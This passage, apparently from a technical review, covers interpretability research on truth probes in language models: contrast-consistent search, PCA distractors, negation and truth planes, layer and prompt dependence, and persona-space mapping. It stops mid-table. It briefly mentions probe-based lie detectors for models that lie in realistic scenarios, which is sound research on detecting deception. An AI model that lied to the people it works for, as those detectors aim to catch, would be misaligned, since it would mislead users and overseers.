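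Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all three methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, and PC1 and k-means improved most. In the PCA plots, true and false answers formed no visible clusters with the default prompt and somewhat clearer ones with the instruction. The other two models showed less systematic differences. A researcher without labels could not know which prompt to trust.

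### Why the loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues prove that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies it. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not, and take a probe with

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two outputs always add to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The final answer is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q). A probe that sorts questions by their last word therefore has the lowest possible loss, as does one that sorts them by the correct answer.

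The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that training will find one. When Farquhar and colleagues published their results, another researcher pointed out an apparent contradiction. A probe that detects "Banana" would give the same output for both texts in a pair, because both end in the same word. Its consistency loss would therefore be high, and CCS should not have found it.

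One of the study's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of the last word and the claimed sentiment:

| End of the text | Output of the probe |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The two outputs in each pair are opposite, so the loss is zero, and the final answer is 1 for every "Banana" pair and 0 for every "Shed" pair. This combination is an exclusive or (XOR). The correct classifier has the same form but uses the review's real sentiment instead of the last word, because a claim is true when it matches the review.

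The critic then asked how such a probe could still work after the normalisation, which removes the difference between "positive" and "negative". The author answered that the normalisation removes only the direction for the claimed sentiment. The combination is equally common among "positive" and "negative" texts, so subtracting each group's average leaves it in place. However, a linear probe can detect the combination only if the model represents it along a separate direction.

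The critic found this surprising as a general claim about language models. If it were true of any two features, a probe trained only on "Banana" texts to detect the claimed sentiment should often fail on "Shed" texts, but probes do not usually fail like that. The author expected an ordinary probe to rely on the more prominent direction for the sentiment and to fail only after normalisation removed it. The author had seen the combination in unpublished PCA plots but regarded the general claim as speculation. Laurito and colleagues, who base their own analysis on the same mechanism, cite later evidence that models represent such combinations.

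They also explain why CCS and PCA give such similar answers. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Normalisation makes the average of each equal to zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far out along the direction, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes a probe consistent. The CCS loss therefore favours directions along which the differences have high variance, as PCA does. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, CCS and PC1 agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

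### How many directions look like truth?

Burns had hoped that a model would represent few enough truth-like features for researchers to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different people and groups believe would help a model predict text from the internet.

The researcher who tested random probes also ran CCS repeatedly, each time allowing only directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first 20 directions were almost equally accurate. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92 to 91 per cent. But removing the single direction between the average true and average false activations reduced even probes trained with labels to chance accuracy.

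Burns replied that the 20 directions might all reflect the same distinction, since many planes can separate two distant clusters in a high-dimensional space. That seems plausible, and it would mean there are fewer than 20 rival features. But it also means a direction can classify true and false statements accurately while capturing only part of the difference between them. This matters for steering, and for experiments that delete a direction to see what the model loses.

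### Removing a known distraction, and finding others

If a distraction divides the data into clusters, researchers can normalise each cluster separately. Laurito and colleagues find the clusters by averaging the two activations in each pair and clustering the results. Averaging cancels the difference between the true and the false text but keeps what both have in common, such as the added word. Within the "Banana" pairs, the combination of word and claimed sentiment adds one constant to all the "positive" texts and another to all the "negative" ones. Subtracting each group's average removes these constants.

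In the test on Mistral-7B, this raised sentiment accuracy from 51 to 81 per cent for PC1 and from 53 to 77 per cent for CCS. In the plot, PC1 now separated the reviews by sentiment instead of by the added word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for distractions that are more likely in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, and altered one randomly chosen solution to each problem. Adding a character who agreed with the solution made every method much less accurate. Changing the solution's tense hardly affected accuracy, so a feature present in half the texts can do little harm if the model does not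 represent it prominently.

They then used real political statements, each labeled for factual accuracy and, unrelatedly, for political leaning. The prompt was about factual accuracy, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. With comments on news sites, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt was about something else, such as sexual content. Combining several principal components avoided this error with the political statements but not with the comments. Methods that used the model's answers instead of its activations also failed, so the problem is not confined to PCA.

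In another test by Canavan and colleagues, which mixed maths solutions with political opinions, some methods learned only to distinguish maths from politics. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need label-free methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

A property can also be too obscure for a label-free method to find. *Internal coherence maximisation*, a newer method, looks for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its limits on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than random guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

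### Simple features take up more of the variance

Variance would be a better guide if it were larger for the features a model relies on most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features that mattered equally for the output. In their basic experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly, including on new data.

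*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The plot of PC1 and PC2 has two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and shows almost no trace of the hard one. A reader would conclude that the network does something very simple. As with feature C above, the hard feature's values are clearly distinct despite its low variance. A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to only about a threefold difference in the distance between classes.

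The network does use the hard feature's direction. When Lampinen and colleagues steered along it, they could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller push than reversing the easy feature's answer. When they kept only the layer's first two principal components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to perform above chance on the hard feature.

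Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. First, networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, there are more ways to compute a hard feature, and a network may spread the feature's variance over several intermediate results. When they trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance of these intermediate results, the gap vanished.

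Rare features also explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because networks learn them later, but part of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. A feature present in 10 per cent of the data adds only 36 per cent as much variance as one present in half of it, even if the classes are equally far apart, because the added variance is q(1 − q)d², where q is the fraction of the data with the feature and d is the distance between the class means.

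t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. With enough easy features it also lost the hard one, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters. Switching methods is therefore not a reliable remedy.

The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In one set of experiments, shape took up more variance than colour in a ResNet image classifier, although the network learned colour faster. Some training settings produced a slight bias towards hard features. Transformers showed similar biases, but they varied between parts of the model, and features with more possible values tended to take up more variance near the output. Variance thus depends partly on how a network learned a feature and how it outputs that feature, so a low share of variance is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

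### What a simplified model misses on new data

A simplified version of a model's representations can preserve everything the model needs for familiar inputs but omit what it needs for new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running models on their simplified representations instead of just plotting them.

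Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket still unmatched. It does this with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (a query) with lists for earlier positions (keys). Plots of these lists suggested that the models worked out how deeply each bracket was nested, then looked for the latest bracket at the right depth, much like a procedure people had written for the task.

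Friedman and colleagues then projected the keys and queries onto their main directions using singular value decomposition, which amounts to PCA without centring. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly on brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, where the original often succeeded despite having seen at most 10 levels in training. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its cluster caused similar failures.

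The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those features were usually enough to find the right bracket in familiar sequences, but new sequences required finer distinctions, which accounted for less of the variance. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original performs on new sequences. A simplification can also overstate the original's ability. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to its single best match, it did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets.

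They found a milder effect in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention component at a time, the models matched their original predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. In the worst case, simplifying a component that helps to copy words from earlier in the code reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code caused no such drop, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

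Friedman and colleagues suggest that computing the main directions from a wider range of data could close part of the gap, since PCA cannot capture variation that is absent from its input. Wider data would not help with features that are present but have little variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network. All of these models were small. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one part of a model at a time, and the effect could be larger when several parts are simplified at once.

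## PCA plots of true and false statements

PCA can separate true statements from false ones if truth is the largest difference left among them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such datasets and plotted a language model's activations for them, and true and false statements fell on opposite sides of the plots. Later studies confirmed that a linear probe can use activations to classify simple factual statements as true or false, but found that the direction the probe needs changes with the layer, the prompt and the kind of task.

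### Datasets that vary little except in truth

Marks and Tegmark wrote most of their statements from templates, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They used only large cities and drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They compared only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because the top principal components mostly followed the sizes of the numbers when smaller ones were included. Other datasets contain translations of Spanish words, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

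Marks and Tegmark gave these statements to LLaMA-13B and recorded the layer 13 activation at each one's final full stop. In the plot of PC1 and PC2, a straight line separated most of the true statements from the false ones. For these datasets, the plot also left out little of the information that distinguishes them. After they removed the top few components, a linear probe could hardly separate the true statements from the false ones.

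They reported several limits on this result. In less uniform datasets, the top components often varied with something other than truth. Statements about companies formed three clusters, one for each of the three templates used to write them. Even among the number comparisons, the top component seemed to vary with how far apart the two numbers were.

The plot also depends on which token the activations come from. The full stop works well because the model appears to gather information about a whole clause at the punctuation that ends it. At the word before the full stop, the top components sometimes reflect which word it is instead of whether the statement is true.

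PCA plots also vary by layer. The earliest layers show nothing useful. A clear separation between true and false statements appears in the early middle layers, and somewhat later for statements joined by "and". In later layers the separation is stronger but no longer lies in the top few components, so a PCA plot of a late layer can look worse than one of a middle layer even though truth is easier to read from the late layer.

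The 2023 version of the paper covered two 13-billion-parameter models and concluded that language models linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. The 2024 revision added a smaller and a larger model and restricted the conclusion to models "at sufficient scale". In the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty".

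### Transfer and intervention

Marks and Tegmark did not rest their case on the plots. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using logistic regression (the standard method for linear probes), contrast-consistent search, and a simpler method that they call mass-mean probing. A mass-mean probe uses the vector from the average false activation to the average true one:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

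Logistic regression tends to find Σ⁻¹θ instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This tilts the direction away from other features that vary in the training data. The tilt improves accuracy on data similar to the training data but can reduce it where those features behave differently.

With every method, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with at least 92 per cent accuracy. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must rely on something more general than a word or a topic.

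The probes might instead detect likely text, since true statements are often more likely than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text with no factual claims, half of it ending in the model's most likely token and half in its 100th most likely. These probes did better than chance on some datasets but generally performed poorly. LLaMA-13B also assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

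They then tested whether the model uses the direction. The prompt contained a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement about a Spanish word. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations at two tokens near the end of that statement, in layers 7 to 13, and recorded how the model's label changed. They scored the effect as

(D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

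where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. A score of 0 means that the shift did nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives a matching score for the reverse change. The results for LLaMA-13B were:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
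| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and their negations, mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely text, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In the strongest case, the model went from giving true statements a 77 per cent probability of TRUE to giving them a 92 per cent probability of FALSE. A direction learned from statements about cities controlled the model's output on Spanish vocabulary, which a plot could not have shown.

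Marks and Tegmark describe the effect of the likely-text directions as much smaller, but the last row supports this only for logistic regression. The mass-mean direction for likely text had 85 per cent of the effect of the direction from cities at making the model treat false statements as true (0.61 against 0.72). The steering results therefore separate truth from likelihood less cleanly than the probe results do.

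They also point out that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial. A direction for "commonly believed" or "verifiable" would have passed every test.

### The word "not"

Before these plots appeared, Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to recognise false statements from activations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which also predates the plots, showed that these truth probes did not carry over to statements with the word "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20 per cent.

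Marks and Tegmark found the same problem in their plots. They plotted statements about cities together with their negations, centring each set separately to keep the word "not" from pushing the two sets apart. True statements separated from false ones in both sets, but along directions at right angles. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other, so the true statements of one set lay on the same side as the false statements of the other.

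They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth in each dataset. It might have a separate truth direction for each kind of statement. Or it might represent truth together with another feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. They favoured the last explanation, partly because probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better and steered the model more strongly.

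In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identified the other feature. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane. One direction in the plane, t_G, separates true from false in general. The other, t_P, depends on polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. It separates true from false one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

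| Statement | Truth | Side along t_G | Side along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | false | − | + |

For statements like these, the last column is positive when the city and country match, whatever the sentence claims. A model could compute this without taking "not" into account.

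*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) calculates both directions from averages. Let t_A be the vector from the average false affirmative statement to the average true one, and t_N the same for negated statements. Then, apart from their lengths,

t_G = t_A + t_N and t_P = t_A − t_N

Adding the two vectors cancels the part that reverses with negation. This is why training on statements and their opposites helps.

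The plane also accounts for the angles in the plots. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and the true and false averages differ by g along t_G and by p along t_P. The cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N is then

(g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

If p is much larger than g, the cosine is close to −1, and true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets, as they did for the number comparisons. If p and g are equal, the cosine is 0 and the lines are perpendicular, as they were for cities. The lines coincide only when g is much larger than p, and a single direction then separates true from false statements in both sets.

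A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction t_A. On negated statements, it usually scores true statements higher than false ones if g exceeds p, and lower if p exceeds g. In the second case, its AUROC on negated statements can fall towards 0, even though the activations contain information about which statements are true.

Bürger and colleagues found the plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and based a lie detector on it. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, the detector's training procedure fits one direction to the truth labels and another to whether each statement is negated, projects every activation onto both, and trains a logistic regression on the two resulting numbers. Bürger and colleagues' conference abstract reports 95 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 82 per cent on lies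 that models told in more realistic scenarios. Their presentation slides give 93.8 per cent for 52 such scenarios.

A reader asked whether the direction t_G is a single feature of the model or a combination of several, and a co-author replied that they could not rule out a combination. The direction had worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and other final tokens, but no set of tests covers every change that might break it.

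*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested a truth axis in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on pairs of statements not used to compute it. The AUROC was 0.938. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.588, above 0.5 because choosing the best of many layers raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. A full linear probe reached 0.989, so the single axis misses some of the information about truth in the activations.

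### The plane changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements, so any of these layers would have seemed a good choice on that evidence alone. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means the probes almost always scored true statements lower than false ones. The same kind of probe worked well on negated statements in the middle layers.

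Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each direction of the plane. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share then shrank.

If we take these shares as stand-ins for p² and g² in the formula above, the angle between the truth lines for affirmative and negated statements is about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-13B, where the lines pointed in opposite directions at layer 8 and were perpendicular by layer 10. The right angle, which had looked like a fact about negation, depends on the layer and appears partway through the model's computation.

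The early probes seem to detect whether the city and the country belong together. The model then combines this with "not" over the next several layers. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is a little loose. A probe that only detected "not" would score 0.5 on affirmative statements, since none of them contains the word, but the early probes were almost perfect on them.

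Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had proposed instead that the negation failure occurs because weaker models don't represent truth consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the kind of probe made little difference to the results.

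This is reasonable evidence that the probes are not at fault, but weaker evidence about the models, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probed only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equal in the instruction-tuned version, so transfer to negations could succeed or fail. Some of the failures might disappear a few layers later. Capability and depth could both matter, since a more capable model may finish the computation in a larger share of its layers.

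Bao and colleagues also checked that probes do not create the truth direction. On statements about animals, the four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 on the trained model.

### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require more than recalling a single fact, such as where Paris is. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, and others required arithmetic with one, two or three operations. For each kind, they measured how much of the variance at layer 25 lay along the truth direction their probe found, and how much lay along the perpendicular direction with the most variance.

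| Kind of statement | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
|---|---|---|
| City in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| City not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count among two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For simple facts, the difference between true and false statements accounts for enough variance to appear in the first few principal components. For arithmetic with one operation, it accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, so an ordinary PCA plot would probably not show it, although a probe separates right from wrong equations well. In an intermediate case, counting among five cities, the probe's AUROC is 0.82, yet right and wrong statements look almost indistinguishable in the plot by Poulis and colleagues,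 even though it uses the truth direction itself as one axis.

Directions learned on easy statements did not transfer to harder ones. A probe trained on single facts worked on negations and on pairs joined by "and", but failed on counts among five cities. Training on counts among two cities helped only slightly, with an AUROC of 0.57 on longer lists. Transfer failed once lists reached three cities. With only two, the model can check each city instead of counting, and true and false statements separate at about the same depth as for single facts. In arithmetic, transfer dropped sharply after one operation.

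Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer and that they read only the last token. The information might be present in another form or at another position.

Truth directions also depend on the prompt. In most of these studies, the model receives only a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were, in many layers, nearly perpendicular to those found with the statement alone. Several differently worded requests gave directions similar to one another.

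Their controls show that the question alone does not explain the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop had almost no effect. Removing the word "Answer" but keeping the question brought the directions back close to those without a prompt. An irrelevant opening sentence, followed by the statement and "Answer:", also moved the directions, though less than the full prompt did. The question and the cue to answer seem to work together, perhaps because the model then prepares to output a verdict instead of continuing the text.

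Asking for a verdict improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic did poorly on simple facts without the question, but their average AUROC was 0.96 with it. This improvement occurred only in the Llama models. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on the counting tasks.

### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

Azizian and colleagues reach the most negative conclusion, that models have several geometries of truth with little in common. But they studied a different property from Marks and Tegmark, who gave a model finished statements and asked whether they could tell from its activations which were true. Azizian and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's own answers to questions were correct.

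If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may process the answer "Sydney" as true. To predict such mistakes, a probe needs other clues, such as how familiar the subject is or how hard the question is. Those clues probably differ between biology and arithmetic, even if the model has one representation of truth for the statements in its input.

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question sets, including general knowledge, biology and school mathematics, mainly using the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes transferred among three general-knowledge sets, but transfer between most other pairs of sets was much worse. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). The researchers conclude that the differences in direction cause the failures to transfer.

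That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They call directions near-orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the cosine expected by chance, but a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 may still reflect something shared.

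Logistic regression probes for two tasks can also differ when the truth direction is the same in both. Suppose that in each task, the averages for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1.5 along the first axis and are equal along the second. The noise has a variance of 1 on each axis, and the correlation between the axes is 0.9 in one task and −0.9 in the other. By the formula Σ⁻¹θ, the two probes point along (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9), so their cosine is 0.10. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on its own task and 0.72 on the other. The mass-mean direction is the same in both tasks and has an AUROC of 0.86 on each.

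Azizian and colleagues used regularisation, which reduces this tilt but may not remove it. Comparing the class averages directly would help show how much of the difference between their probes comes from the tilt.

They also present a t-SNE plot in which most tasks form separate clusters, with right and wrong answers mixed inside them, and say that it confirms their hypothesis. The plot is poor evidence for this, because biology questions and arithmetic problems differ in topic, vocabulary and format, and would form separate clusters whether or not the hypothesis is true. t-SNE also does not preserve directions, so the plot could look the same even if one vector separated right from wrong answers inside every cluster.

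Their stronger evidence comes from training on several tasks at once. Probes trained on six of the sets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. So did a more complex classifier that could switch between 16 small networks. Whatever the cause, someone who trains a correctness probe cannot assume that it will work on a new kind of question.

Other studies found more transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that using more varied datasets improved transfer significantly, while the number of examples mattered less. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Although these directions were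 nearly perpendicular, the one from the science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 12.9 percentage points for a Gemma model, 8.6 for a Llama and 4.8 for a Qwen. In other combinations it lowered accuracy.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to question-and-answer pairs, mostly with supplied answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The statement-trained probes also worked when the prompt supplied the facts, for example in a reading passage. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes' output seems to depend on whether the final answer is correct, with the rest of the prompt serving as context.

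For trivia questions, Bao and colleagues sampled the model's own answers, as Azizian and colleagues did. The model was right 55.3 per cent of the time. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 7 per cent of the right ones. A truth direction learned from simple statements therefore helps to predict correctness in factual recall, but the probe still accepted most of the wrong answers. This is roughly what one would expect if the model represents many of its own errors as true.

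### How a model could come to encode truth

Language models learn to predict both true and false text, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict the next sentence better.

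They tested this on artificial sequences of four tokens, made up of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts gains by checking the opening pair, because a wrong attribute there means that its memory is no guide to the next one. With many possible attributes, the gain in bits is

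H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even the smaller incentive was enough for the model to learn to encode truth. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After around 7,500 batches, a linear encoding of truth appeared quite suddenly, and the model became less confident after false pairs.

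Ravfogel and colleagues explain the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. The subject contributes a vector for the attribute the model predicts, minus a vector for the subject itself. The attribute contributes a vector for the subject it belongs to, minus a vector for the attribute itself. If the subject and attribute match, these contributions cancel. With all coefficients equal to 1, their sum has length 0 for a true pair and length 2 for a false one.

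The network then normalises the activation, dividing it by its length. The activation is shorter after a true pair, so normalisation enlarges what remains, including the prediction of the next attribute, and the model becomes more confident. In the trained network, a linear probe did no better than guessing before this step but could detect truth after it.

The evidence that real text has the required pattern is weak. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false", so the result may only show that an article that denies one event is more likely to deny another.

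Ravfogel and colleagues found better support in tests on Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages that people speak. The model was about 4.5 times less likely to give the correct answer after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and last layers. Steering along the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth encoding can arise, and probably not the only one.

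The artificial data contain no negations, but this mechanism may help to explain the early layers. It compares an attribute with the information the model has stored about the subject. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would both count as a match, which is how t_P behaves. To represent whether the whole sentence is true, the model would then have to combine the match with "not".

Every study that looked has found that linear probes on middle and later layers can separate true from false short statements about well-known facts, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The claim that a single direction keeps its meaning across layers, prompts and kinds of task has not held up. It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth. In the artificial data, the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject, and a model trained on human text could likewise be tracking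 what people usually write. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Separating the two would require statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right.

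## Persona space and the Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, so it can write in the voice of a physician, a pirate or a ghost. Later training teaches it to reply by default as one character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to map the characters that three models can play and find the default Assistant among them. In the resulting plot, the Assistant lies near one edge of a cloud of roles. The paper describes this "persona space" as fairly low-dimensional, with a main axis that measures how Assistant-like a role is.

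If a chatbot's character varied in only a few ways, developers could detect unwanted changes and correct them. Steering experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that this works to some extent. But the small number of dimensions results in large part from averaging, and the direction they recommend for steering is not a principal component.

### From 1,200 responses to one point

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. It also helped them write five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role for each model.

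A separate language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues dropped the last kind and put the other two in separate groups, keeping only groups with at least ten responses. One role could therefore produce two groups, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". For each group, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all response tokens to get a role vector. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean role vector and applied PCA.

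Explaining 70 per cent of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, PC1 ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and analysts. The models have different activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues compared components by how roles scored on them. They measured each role vector's cosine similarity to a component and correlated these values between models.

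| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | near 0 |

The default Assistant's position is the average of the activations from responses to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none. Each component was scaled so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on PC1 and 0.27 to 0.50 from it on the next nine components, so of these ten, it was close to an extreme only on PC1. This is better evidence for the meaning of PC1 than a list of role names, because the components were computed from the role vectors alone.

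Still, PC1 depends on which roles are on the list. Rare features add little variance, so a list with few ghosts and bards would give theatrical roles less weight. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. When they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, PC1 ran roughly from calm, conscientious traits to flippant, impulsive ones, and was again similar across the models, with correlations above 0.81.

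### What averaging does to the number of dimensions

Suppose the role contributes a variance of 1 to a model's activations, and everything else that differs between responses, such as topic and wording, contributes 9. The role then accounts for 10 per cent of the variance across single responses. Averaging 1,200 independent responses for each role leaves the role's variance at 1 but reduces the rest to 9/1,200, or 0.0075, so the role accounts for 99.3 per cent of the variance across the averages.

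The number of components changes even more. Let the role's variance be spread equally over five directions, and the other variance over 900 more.

| | Single responses | Averages of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the role | 1 | 1 |
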